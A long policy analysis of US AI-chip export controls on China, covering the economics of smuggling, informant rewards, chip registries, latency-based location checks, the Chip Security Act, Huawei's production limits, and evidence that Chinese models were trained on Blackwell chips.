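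A smuggler caught after the sale has already been paid. If the government can fine the smuggler but can't recover the proceeds, the deal is profitable on average as long as p is below m/f. That raises the break-even risk from 8.5% to 14% for Mike's deal and from 26% to 53% for Zhou's. Collecting the fine and recovering all the proceeds would restore the original thresholds, so seizing the money in a smuggler's bank accounts can be as useful as seizing the servers.

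Higher fines can't easily make up for a low chance of getting caught, because the fines needed are larger than a shell company could pay. If the chance is 5%, it would take a fine of more than four times the value of the goods to make Mike's deal unprofitable, and 19 times for Zhou's.

The largest omission from this calculation is prison. Lui faces more than 20 years if convicted on every count. At a 5% risk and f = 2, the organiser of Zhou's deal would still expect to make about $43 million, so prison would have to seem as bad as losing roughly $860 million to outweigh the profit. An employee who gets $1 million for helping would refuse if prison seemed as bad as losing $19 million. The threat of prison therefore deters employees and minor partners much more than the organiser, and it hardly deters someone who stays in China.

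The calculation also leaves out freight, brokers' fees and bribes, which reduce the profit. It treats the markup as fixed, although buyers may pay more when smuggling gets riskier. A government-backed buyer may also accept losses that no trader would, as Soviet collectors did.

### Rewards for informants

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which has passed the Senate but still needs House approval, aims to raise the chance of getting caught. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, people whose original information leads to a successful case would receive 10–30% of the fines collected. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. The act would also protect employees from retaliation.

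An informant in the Applied Materials case could have received a reward of between $25 million and $76 million. An employee offered $1 million to ignore a suspicious order would have a strong reason to report it instead. The organiser would have to trust everyone who knew about the plan, and smuggling on the scale of the Supermicro case needs salespeople, engineers, drivers and auditors, so there are many potential informants.

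But the reward depends on the fines the government collects, so a tip about a shell company in Hong Kong might stop a shipment and earn the informant nothing. The programme would work best against large companies, while smugglers with no American assets would have less to fear. It could also bring in more reports than about 540 staff can investigate, especially if companies use it to cause trouble for competitors. Even so, it looks like a cheaper way to find hidden schemes than hiring enough inspectors to visit every data centre, and the fines would pay for it.

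### Certified distributors

Harithas's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes closing off the resale market. The US government would certify chip distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies with digital waybills, which are harder to forge than paper. A shipping company would have to tell BIS if a consignment didn't arrive within a set time, so that officers could investigate promptly.

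This would help most with small resellers and with goods that disappear in transit. It would also give BIS a list of legitimate sellers, and honest buyers would have little reason to buy from anyone else. One drawback is that small distributors might struggle to meet the requirements and leave the market to larger competitors.

Certification would have been less effective against the biggest alleged schemes. Supermicro is the kind of company that would qualify, and prosecutors say the people who deceived its auditors worked for it or with it. Megaspeed was an established Nvidia partner that received its orders openly. A waybill shows that a server reached the declared address, but someone can move it a month later.

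## Checking where chips are after sale

A chip can change hands for years after its export is licensed. A Malaysian data centre that passes every check in January can sell its servers in June without BIS or the original seller finding out. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) noted that there was no way to know a chip's location or owner after export. Governments can inspect chips in person, keep a registry of who owns each one, or use the chips to help verify their own location.

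### Inspecting a sample

An inspector can detect missing servers by checking a random sample, without seeing every server. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 servers a site should hold are missing. Each server the inspector picks has a 95% chance of being there, so the chance that 60 picks are all there is about 0.95^60, or 4.6%. A check of 60 servers therefore finds at least one missing server about 95% of the time.

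The number of checks needed depends heavily on the share of servers missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. Sixty checks work just as well on 10,000 servers with 500 missing. But if the operator has sold only 10 of its 1,000 servers, 60 checks find a gap just 46% of the time, and the inspector would need about 260 checks to get back to 95%.

Sampling is therefore good at catching large-scale diversion. At Megaspeed, about 37% of the imported chips were missing from Nvidia's count, so ten random checks would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Finding out where the missing chips had gone was harder.

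The calculation also assumes that the operator can't fill the gaps with dummy servers, as the Supermicro defendants allegedly did. If an inspector recognises a dummy only half the time, the chance of finding a problem in the first example falls from 95% to 78%. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) advises inspectors to test whether the equipment runs and to look for tampered labels. A stronger check is to switch on a chip and have it prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it.

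Site visits are expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald also describe two cheaper checks. In one, the operator's staff carry a camera through the data centre while an auditor tells them which rack to open. The auditor's unpredictable requests make it harder to fake the video with AI, but not impossible.

In the other, BIS picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. This should not disrupt a data centre much, because operators already replace faulty chips. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 Nvidia chips a year. A smuggler could fly a chip back from Shenzhen in time, but would first have to get it out of a customer's server and through customs, and repeat this for every later request.

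### A registry of chips and owners

Inspectors need to know which chips should be at a site. BIS has licence applications and export filings, but these show past shipments rather than what a data centre holds today. CNAS proposes that companies notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip, which would in effect create a registry.

A registry would expose some false claims without an inspection, for example if two data centres reported the same serial number. It would also help trace chips that turn up in the wrong place. It could have shown who last claimed to own each of the servers that reporters found through Chinese loan filings.

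The main weakness of a registry is that it relies on what owners declare. A smuggler can keep reporting that a server is in Johor after sending it to Shenzhen, although an inspector can visit the declared building to check. Foreign resellers would also have to report their sales, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every country would cooperate. Chips sold before the registry began would be missing unless their owners registered them.

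### Timing a chip's reply

A location check can test an owner's declaration without a visit. It relies on a trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, and works like this:

1. The landmark sends the chip a signed challenge containing a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip checks the landmark's signature, signs the number with its own secret key and sends it back.
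3. The landmark checks the chip's signature and records how long the exchange took.
4. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travels for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km. The chip can't answer early because it needs the random number first.

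Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur is not in mainland China. For a landmark in Bangkok, the limit would have to be about 8 milliseconds, because the southern tip of Yunnan is only about 830 km away.

A long delay doesn't show where a chip is. A reply that takes 60 milliseconds could come from China, or from a chip near the landmark on a congested network. The owner could also delay the reply on purpose. An honest owner can repeat the test, because congestion only adds time and one fast reply is enough to show that the chip is nearby. A practical rule would therefore require owners to prove regularly that their chips are close to a landmark, and trigger an investigation of any owner who can't.

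Real cables take detours and network equipment adds delays, so a 10-millisecond reply usually comes from much closer than 1,000 km. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes methods that use past measurements to estimate the most likely location. These estimates are more precise than the maximum distance but easier to fool, because a smuggler with a private fibre line can make a distant chip look close. Private fibre can't extend the 1,000 km limit, but a radio link can, because its signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond. A cautious checker would therefore assume that a 10-millisecond reply could come from up to 1,500 km away, which still rules out mainland China when measured from Kuala Lumpur.

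One landmark is enough to show that a chip is outside China when the whole circle around the landmark lies outside China. Finding the chip's position takes at least three landmarks, whose circles overlap in a small area. Countries that border China need landmarks close to their data centres. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. The top of that range is about what 370 H100s cost at launch.

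### What the check assumes about keys

The timing shows that the device that signed the number was nearby. That device is certain to be the chip only if the key has never left the chip. Someone who extracted the key could put it in an ordinary computer in Malaysia and use that computer to sign replies for a chip in Shenzhen. If the key sits in a separate security module on the circuit board, a smuggler might ship the processor and leave the module behind.

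Extracting a key from a well-protected chip is difficult, but a state has the resources to try. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) cites research on using lasers to extract secrets from chips and on identifying a graphics chip by its characteristic errors. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that stronger physical protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than on existing chips.

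The landmarks have to be secure too, since anyone who controls one can report false times. The method also can't follow a chip in a shipping container, because the chip has to be running and connected to a network. A stolen shipment would show up only later, as a group of chips that never responded.

### What has been tested

The methods are at very different stages. The table separates what people have done from what remains unproven.

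| Method | Done so far | Still unproven |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | BIS and Nvidia have visited data centres | Reliable detection of staged equipment |
| Video inspection | Nuclear and missile inspectors have used fixed cameras | Resistance to live AI-generated video |
| Random return of chips | Nothing in export control | Whether owners would comply in time |
| Worldwide chip registry | Proposals only | Cooperation from foreign resellers |
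| Timed replies | A basic prototype on Nvidia's H100 | Large-scale use against owners who try to cheat |

Researchers disagree about how soon timed replies could be ready. Avellar and Grunewald say governments could introduce them in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates them as highly feasible but estimates that they would take two to four years. According to the paper, the H100 may not be secure enough against an owner who reinstalls older chip software, so some checks might need new chips. Both estimates could be right, since a system that catches careless smugglers takes less work than one that can withstand a government.

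Before 1991, international nuclear inspectors concentrated on facilities Iraq had declared and missed its secret weapons programme. A chip inspector who visits only registered data centres could likewise miss an unregistered one, so BIS would still need informants and shipping records.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The original bill, the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required location verification on every covered chip within 180 days. Two months later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline to a year and allowed audits or company certifications instead of location verification.

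The fullest recent version is the one that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the defence bill in June. The final text may differ. Under the June version:

- The Commerce Department would report to Congress on possible mechanisms within 210 days, propose rules within 270 days and finish them within a year.
- Every controlled data-centre chip sent abroad would need a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted it to an arms-embargoed country.
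- Companies could use site audits, timed replies to a landmark or another method that the department accepts. An American company that keeps secure control of its chips could instead certify regularly that it still has them all.
- The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies.
- It could keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information.
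- It could make companies report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after giving them time to fix a fault.

The act would therefore permit a registry and timed replies without requiring either. Its effect would depend largely on how strictly the department judged the certifications. The department could also waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they put an undue burden on American competitiveness, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

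The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Ten people who also have to write rules and process licences can't inspect many data centres, so companies or private auditors would have to do most of the checking. The office also expects companies without licences to spend less than $214 million a year supplying information. This figure leaves out the cost to industry of requirements tied to an export licence, because federal law doesn't count them as mandates.

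### Nvidia's position and its own software

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill's requirements as untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment on his account. Nvidia argued in October that known diversion was negligible compared with the computing power China already had.

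Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, introduced in December 2025, weakens the technical objection because it helps customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia says customers install a small program on each server to report on its condition. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require some foreign cloud providers that specialise in AI to use the tool, so that they can show BIS which chips they have and where. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

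That is less than half the number of chips that reportedly passed through the network around Alice Huang. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool can cryptographically confirm the identity of Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not of older Hopper chips. Most of the chips in that network were Hoppers. An owner might be able to feed the tool false data about a Hopper chip without extracting a key.

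Nvidia hasn't given a timetable or explained how it will verify locations during audits, though it has told Reuters that it is developing a method based on the communication delay between chips and its own servers. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has disclosed no penalties for customers who don't comply. Nvidia could impose a strong penalty by refusing to sell them more chips. But it would be enforcing the rule against its own customers, so BIS would need access to the raw results as well as Nvidia's summary.

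### The dispute over back doors

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in its H20 chip. A back door is a hidden way for an outsider to get into or control a system. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and American experts' claims that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 had a back door. Nvidia denied that its chips had one, and its chief security officer wrote that building in a kill switch would give hackers a target.

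Some American critics make a related objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that compulsory location features could compromise the systems that use the chips. Supporters reply that the act doesn't require a particular technology. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a campaign page, says that audits would protect data centres that stay off the internet, and that companies rather than the government would prove where their chips are.

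The Chinese complaint is a poor description of timed replies, because a chip can sign a random number without giving anyone access to its owner's data or a way to switch it off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes that a chip measure its own distance from a landmark and report only that it is in a permitted area. The cybersecurity objection is stronger, because any program that answers messages from outside can contain flaws. A registry showing the location of every advanced chip would also be valuable to foreign spies.

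Chinese buyers also have some reason to worry that later rules could allow chips to be disabled remotely. The June text says that nothing in the act directs the department to require a kill switch, but it doesn't forbid the department from requiring one under other powers. An earlier version would have required officials to study ways to modify the functionality of illegally acquired chips. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence to operate before connecting. Whoever issued the licences could then disable a chip remotely, which a location check can't do.

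## Judging whether the controls achieve their aim

Whether the controls work depends on what they are for, so each aim needs its own test. A control can pass one test and fail another. Even if BIS knew where every chip was, it would still need these tests to judge whether keeping chips out of China had made a difference.

| Aim | What to measure | Weakness of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Less computing for China | China's share of the world's AI computing power | Ignores how well developers use their chips |
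| Slower Chinese models | Months between an American model and an equally good Chinese one | Distillation and published research also affect the lag |
| No military use | Restricted chips in military projects | Armed forces keep their computers secret |
| Time gained | When China reaches an ability, compared with when it would have done so without controls | Nobody can observe the second date |

The controls' effect on military use is the hardest to test. A weapons laboratory with 1,000 H100s would hold about 0.04% of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates China has, so China's share could fall by half without affecting the laboratory. Purchase records show a few dozen restricted chips at Chinese universities and research institutes, but no public figure covers the armed forces. The rest of the evidence concerns computing power and models.

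### What China would have had without controls

The first controls came less than eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off the worldwide rush for AI chips, so there is no earlier period of high demand and free trade to compare with. The controls also changed often, and for much of the time they let Chinese companies buy Nvidia chips designed to fit the limits.

Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer chips than American ones even without the controls. King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* puts private AI investment in the United States at about 12 times China's. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But a shortage of chips limits how many customers a company can serve, so the controls may have caused some of the revenue gap.

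A rough estimate of how many chips the controls deny China depends heavily on assumed demand. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If Chinese companies could have bought 10% of them, they would have received 2.3 million. Subtracting Huawei's estimated output of 880,000 and the roughly 480,000 smuggled in 2025 leaves about 0.9 million denied in one year. At 20%, the figure would be 3.2 million. Both shares are guesses, and the subtraction makes the results too low because it assumes that China would have had no Huawei chips under free trade.

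### China's computing power and Huawei's output

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled and rented chips, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is 14% of the world total of about 20 million, with a range of 9% to 24%. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate is 10%, which leaves out rented chips. By either estimate, China is far behind the United States, which has 72% by Epoch AI's method. Epoch AI also found that the share Chinese companies own through recorded purchases has fallen over time.

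New domestic production won't soon reverse this. Huawei should nearly double its output, from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026. But its Ascend 950 has about half the H100's 8-bit speed, so Huawei's total output of computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the high end of Epoch AI's range. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 by early 2028. That is slow growth in a market where sales of computing power multiply by 2.5 each year.

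High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's production. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The table shows Epoch AI's central estimate of where the memory for this year's chips comes from.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese factories can supply |
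| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung memory, plus some smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese memory, Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much computing power in 2026, because it would have 73 times as much usable memory and get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028, Nvidia's memory advantage should shrink to 11 times as the Chinese maker CXMT expands, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte should grow to 9 times, leaving an overall gap of about 100 to 1.

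These ratios are too low as a forecast of Huawei's total output because they exclude the 950PR, which makes up half of this year's units. They also compare arithmetic speed, but memory bandwidth matters more for running models. By bandwidth, Huawei's output of chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory would be 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar.

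Manufacturing is the other limit. Huawei's foundry, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Huawei can make up some of the difference by putting more silicon in each package, but larger packages fail more often. Epoch AI expects Huawei's Ascend chips to come close to Nvidia's B200 for the first time in late 2028, four years after the B200 appeared.

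The outcome after 2028 is less certain. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be only 12–18% of the output Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028, but several times all the computing power China has now. A government that wants to limit China's share of computing power would still count this as a success, but one that wants to keep China below a fixed amount would not.

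### The gap between Chinese and American models

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than one would expect from the computing figures, even if one accepts the eight-month lag that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found for DeepSeek's V4. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding on the ranking site Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

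That headline goes too far. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it well behind the best American models at attacking software. CAISI notes that its score for Kimi K3's hacking ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so neither result is enough to judge how good the model is overall.

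Evaluators also disagree about the trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI sees the gap widening, while an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows it holding steady. The British institute, which compared models only on cyber tasks, found the gap narrowing from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. CAISI has an interest in showing an American lead, but it also uses two tests whose questions developers haven't seen, and a model tuned to public benchmarks would do worse on those.

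Measuring the lag in months can obscure a large difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task, so if one model solves half the tasks, a model 400 points below it solves about one in eleven. When American models improve quickly, Chinese models can stay eight months behind while the difference in ability grows.

The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, by Epoch AI's count. Computing power is growing 2.5-fold a year, so if model quality depended only on a country's total, Chinese models would be a little over two years behind (2.5 × 2.5 is about 6). The measured lag is a third of that or less. Distillation, published research and efficient model designs probably explain much of why the lag is shorter. American companies also use many of their chips to serve customers, so the gap between individual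 training runs may be smaller than the gap between countries.

### What Chinese developers say about shortages

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. In 2025 the shortage was most visible in the service users received. Moonshot acknowledged complaints that its Kimi K2 model was extremely slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a release to avoid similar trouble, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Publishing weights openly helps with the shortage, because companies abroad can serve the model on their own Nvidia chips.

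According to a leaked transcript from July 2026, Liang told investors that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he compared to 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, finds the four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models but too generous to Huawei for training, where one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten of Huawei's Ascend chips. By his estimate, the Huawei chips could handle DeepSeek's current users and much of its later-stage training, but the leak doesn't show that they did the initial training of V4.

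Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) concludes that Chinese laboratories often run models on domestic chips but rarely use them for the first and most expensive stage of training a large model. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

The main exception is Meituan, a delivery company, which says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham finds the claim technically plausible but can't verify it. LongCat performs below the leading models.

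Statements from Chinese companies need some caution, because a company may gain from understating or exaggerating the controls' effect. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that domestic chipmakers had largely overcome the American curbs, but Huawei sells substitutes for the restricted chips. A model developer looking for investors may want to blame its delays on chips. The choice of hardware for expensive training runs is better evidence, since a failed run sets the developer back months.

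### Did developers train Chinese models on banned Blackwell chips?

In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips. The official believed the chips were in Inner Mongolia and expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of them, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. In July the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using more of them in Thailand. Neither official published evidence.

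On 12 November 2026 the research group Unemployment Labs, led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published a technical test. Before training starts, a developer fills the model with random numbers, which an algorithm called Philox generates from a starting value, or seed. The chip divides this work among its processor blocks, so the place where each number ends up depends on how many blocks the chip has. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* gives the counts:

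- Nvidia's older Hopper chips, such as the H100, have 132 blocks.
- The B200 and B300 have 148.
- The GB200 and GB300 have 152.

Training changes most of a model's random starting weights, but some barely move. DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations of random seed and chip to find those that reproduced the nearly unchanged weights. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper.

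DePue tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time, according to Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI*. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports that for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a real B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of numbers, 445 of them exactly, while an H100 could not. Coincidence can't explain that many exact matches. Soha adds that unnamed researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly checked the results, but that no outside group had fully repeated the hardware tests by mid-November.

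A match identifies the chip that created the starting numbers. A developer could in principle have moved the model to other chips for training, though it would have had little reason to. The findings also "do not establish where the chips were located", according to the study as quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). If the chips were in Inner Mongolia, they were almost certainly smuggled, but the developers may have rented them legally if they were in Thailand or Malaysia.

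No company has issued a detailed denial. The Vanguard found no comment from the four companies, and in February Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek didn't reply. UA.News' *Study finds Blackwell traces in Chinese AI models* reports only Nvidia's general defence that Megaspeed's data centres are legitimate. The companies' silence proves nothing, since an admission could expose them or their suppliers to penalties.

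DePue estimates that five of the training runs together needed about 12,000 Blackwells (range 7,000 to 22,000), but says he isn't confident in these numbers. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, 12,000 Blackwells would be only about 1% of China's estimated computing power. The controls can therefore limit China's total computing power while its best developers still get enough chips for their most important models. The same evidence suggests that those developers don't yet consider Huawei's chips a good substitute.

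### How Beijing has changed the balance

China's government has also kept Nvidia chips out. *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (Tom's Hardware) describes a stalemate over the H200 earlier in 2026. American rules required Chinese buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told its companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad. Some sales later went through, but Beijing was evidently willing to give up computing power in the short term to guarantee customers for domestic chips.

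China is also paying to build the industry. King's College London describes a national fund of about $138 billion for AI, chips and quantum computing, alongside provincial funds. Private investment has followed. Shares in the memory maker CXMT rose by nearly 500% on their first day of trading in July 2026, and ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT. More money should ease the memory shortage, but SMIC still can't buy the lithography machines it needs.

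China has leverage as a supplier too, because it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for motors, weapons and factory machines. In 2025 it restricted exports of several rare earths and magnets. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes this as a response to American technology controls, though new American tariffs were the more immediate cause. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to let Nvidia resume chip sales to China to restart the rare earth shipments.

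If Lutnick's account is right, China used one supply restriction to get another loosened within months. In October 2025 it announced licensing rules, similar to the American foreign direct product rule, for foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. In November the two governments suspended those rules and the American Affiliates Rule for a year.

Other countries have rare-earth deposits and can build refineries, but doing so takes years, so China's threat works best in the short term. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, so China would be more vulnerable in a broader break in trade.

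### What the controls cost exporters and allies

Nvidia's H20 sales fell by $4 billion in the quarter after the April 2025 ban. The drop equals about 12% of its data-centre computing revenue that quarter, which still rose 50% from a year earlier to $33.8 billion. Nvidia also sold about $650 million worth of H20s to customers outside China. By early 2026 it had told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market.

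Chips are scarce, so for now Nvidia can limit its losses by selling to American companies instead. South Korean memory makers also lost a customer, which had stockpiled millions of memory stacks, but they can sell everything they make elsewhere. The losses would be much larger if supply caught up with demand.

ASML is more exposed because it still relies on China for about a fifth of its revenue. Its customers there are also the most likely to switch to domestic tools if they can.

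### Three views, and what would change them

Supporters of the controls point to the gap in computing power. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should remain. CNAS argues that the chip shortage strengthens the case for now. Supporters don't need the controls to be airtight, because a Chinese company that smuggles or rents chips, or uses several Huawei Ascend chips in place of one Nvidia chip, still pays more for computing.

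The chip production figures support the view that the controls are working well, but the gap between US and Chinese models supports it less. People who hold this view should reconsider it if Huawei makes several million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese memory, instead of the roughly 1 million that Epoch AI expects. They should also reconsider if Chinese models match US models on unseen tests for several releases in a row, because a computing gap that no longer slowed Chinese models would serve little purpose.

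Nvidia argues that the policy has "already largely backfired" by giving up a huge market and strengthening rivals. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Huawei's software also improves when Chinese developers have to use its chips, because they find faults and help fix them.

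However, Beijing set out its plan to lead the world in AI in 2017, and Huawei launched its first Ascend chips in 2018, both before the 2022 controls. A lack of memory also limits Huawei's output more than a lack of customers does. Letting Nvidia sell freely in China would therefore take few sales from Huawei now, though it might discourage investment in the longer term.

Nvidia's case would be much stronger if Huawei began winning large orders in other countries, or if Huawei's chips improved faster than Epoch AI predicts. The best test would be a lasting reopening of the Chinese market. If Chinese companies went back to Nvidia and ordered fewer of Huawei's Ascend chips, Nvidia would be right that its sales hold back a rival. If Beijing kept those companies from buying Nvidia's chips, as it did with the H20, removing the American controls would not restore Nvidia's market in China.

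Others think efficient training has made restricting chips a weak means of control. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* calls the blockade a catalyst for both efficient Chinese models and domestic chips. A Stanford analysis, reported in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, links the embargo to designs that use only part of the model for each token. LongCat, for example, has 1.6 trillion weights but uses about 48 billion per token, which cuts its training computation by a factor of 33.

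Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3's initial training took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the 10^26 threshold that American rules once used. Such a run would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, compared with five days on as many GB300s. A determined developer could wait that long, but the final run may be a fifth or less of the computing a project needs, because developers also test designs and train smaller versions first. They then need chips to serve users. American laboratories can also adopt the same efficient designs.

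This view would gain strong support if a Chinese company trained a frontier model entirely on a modest number of domestic chips, without distilling an American model. A lag that grew as American companies trained on ever larger clusters would be evidence against it. DePue's test could help distinguish the two, but only for models with published weights and only until developers learn to hide the traces.
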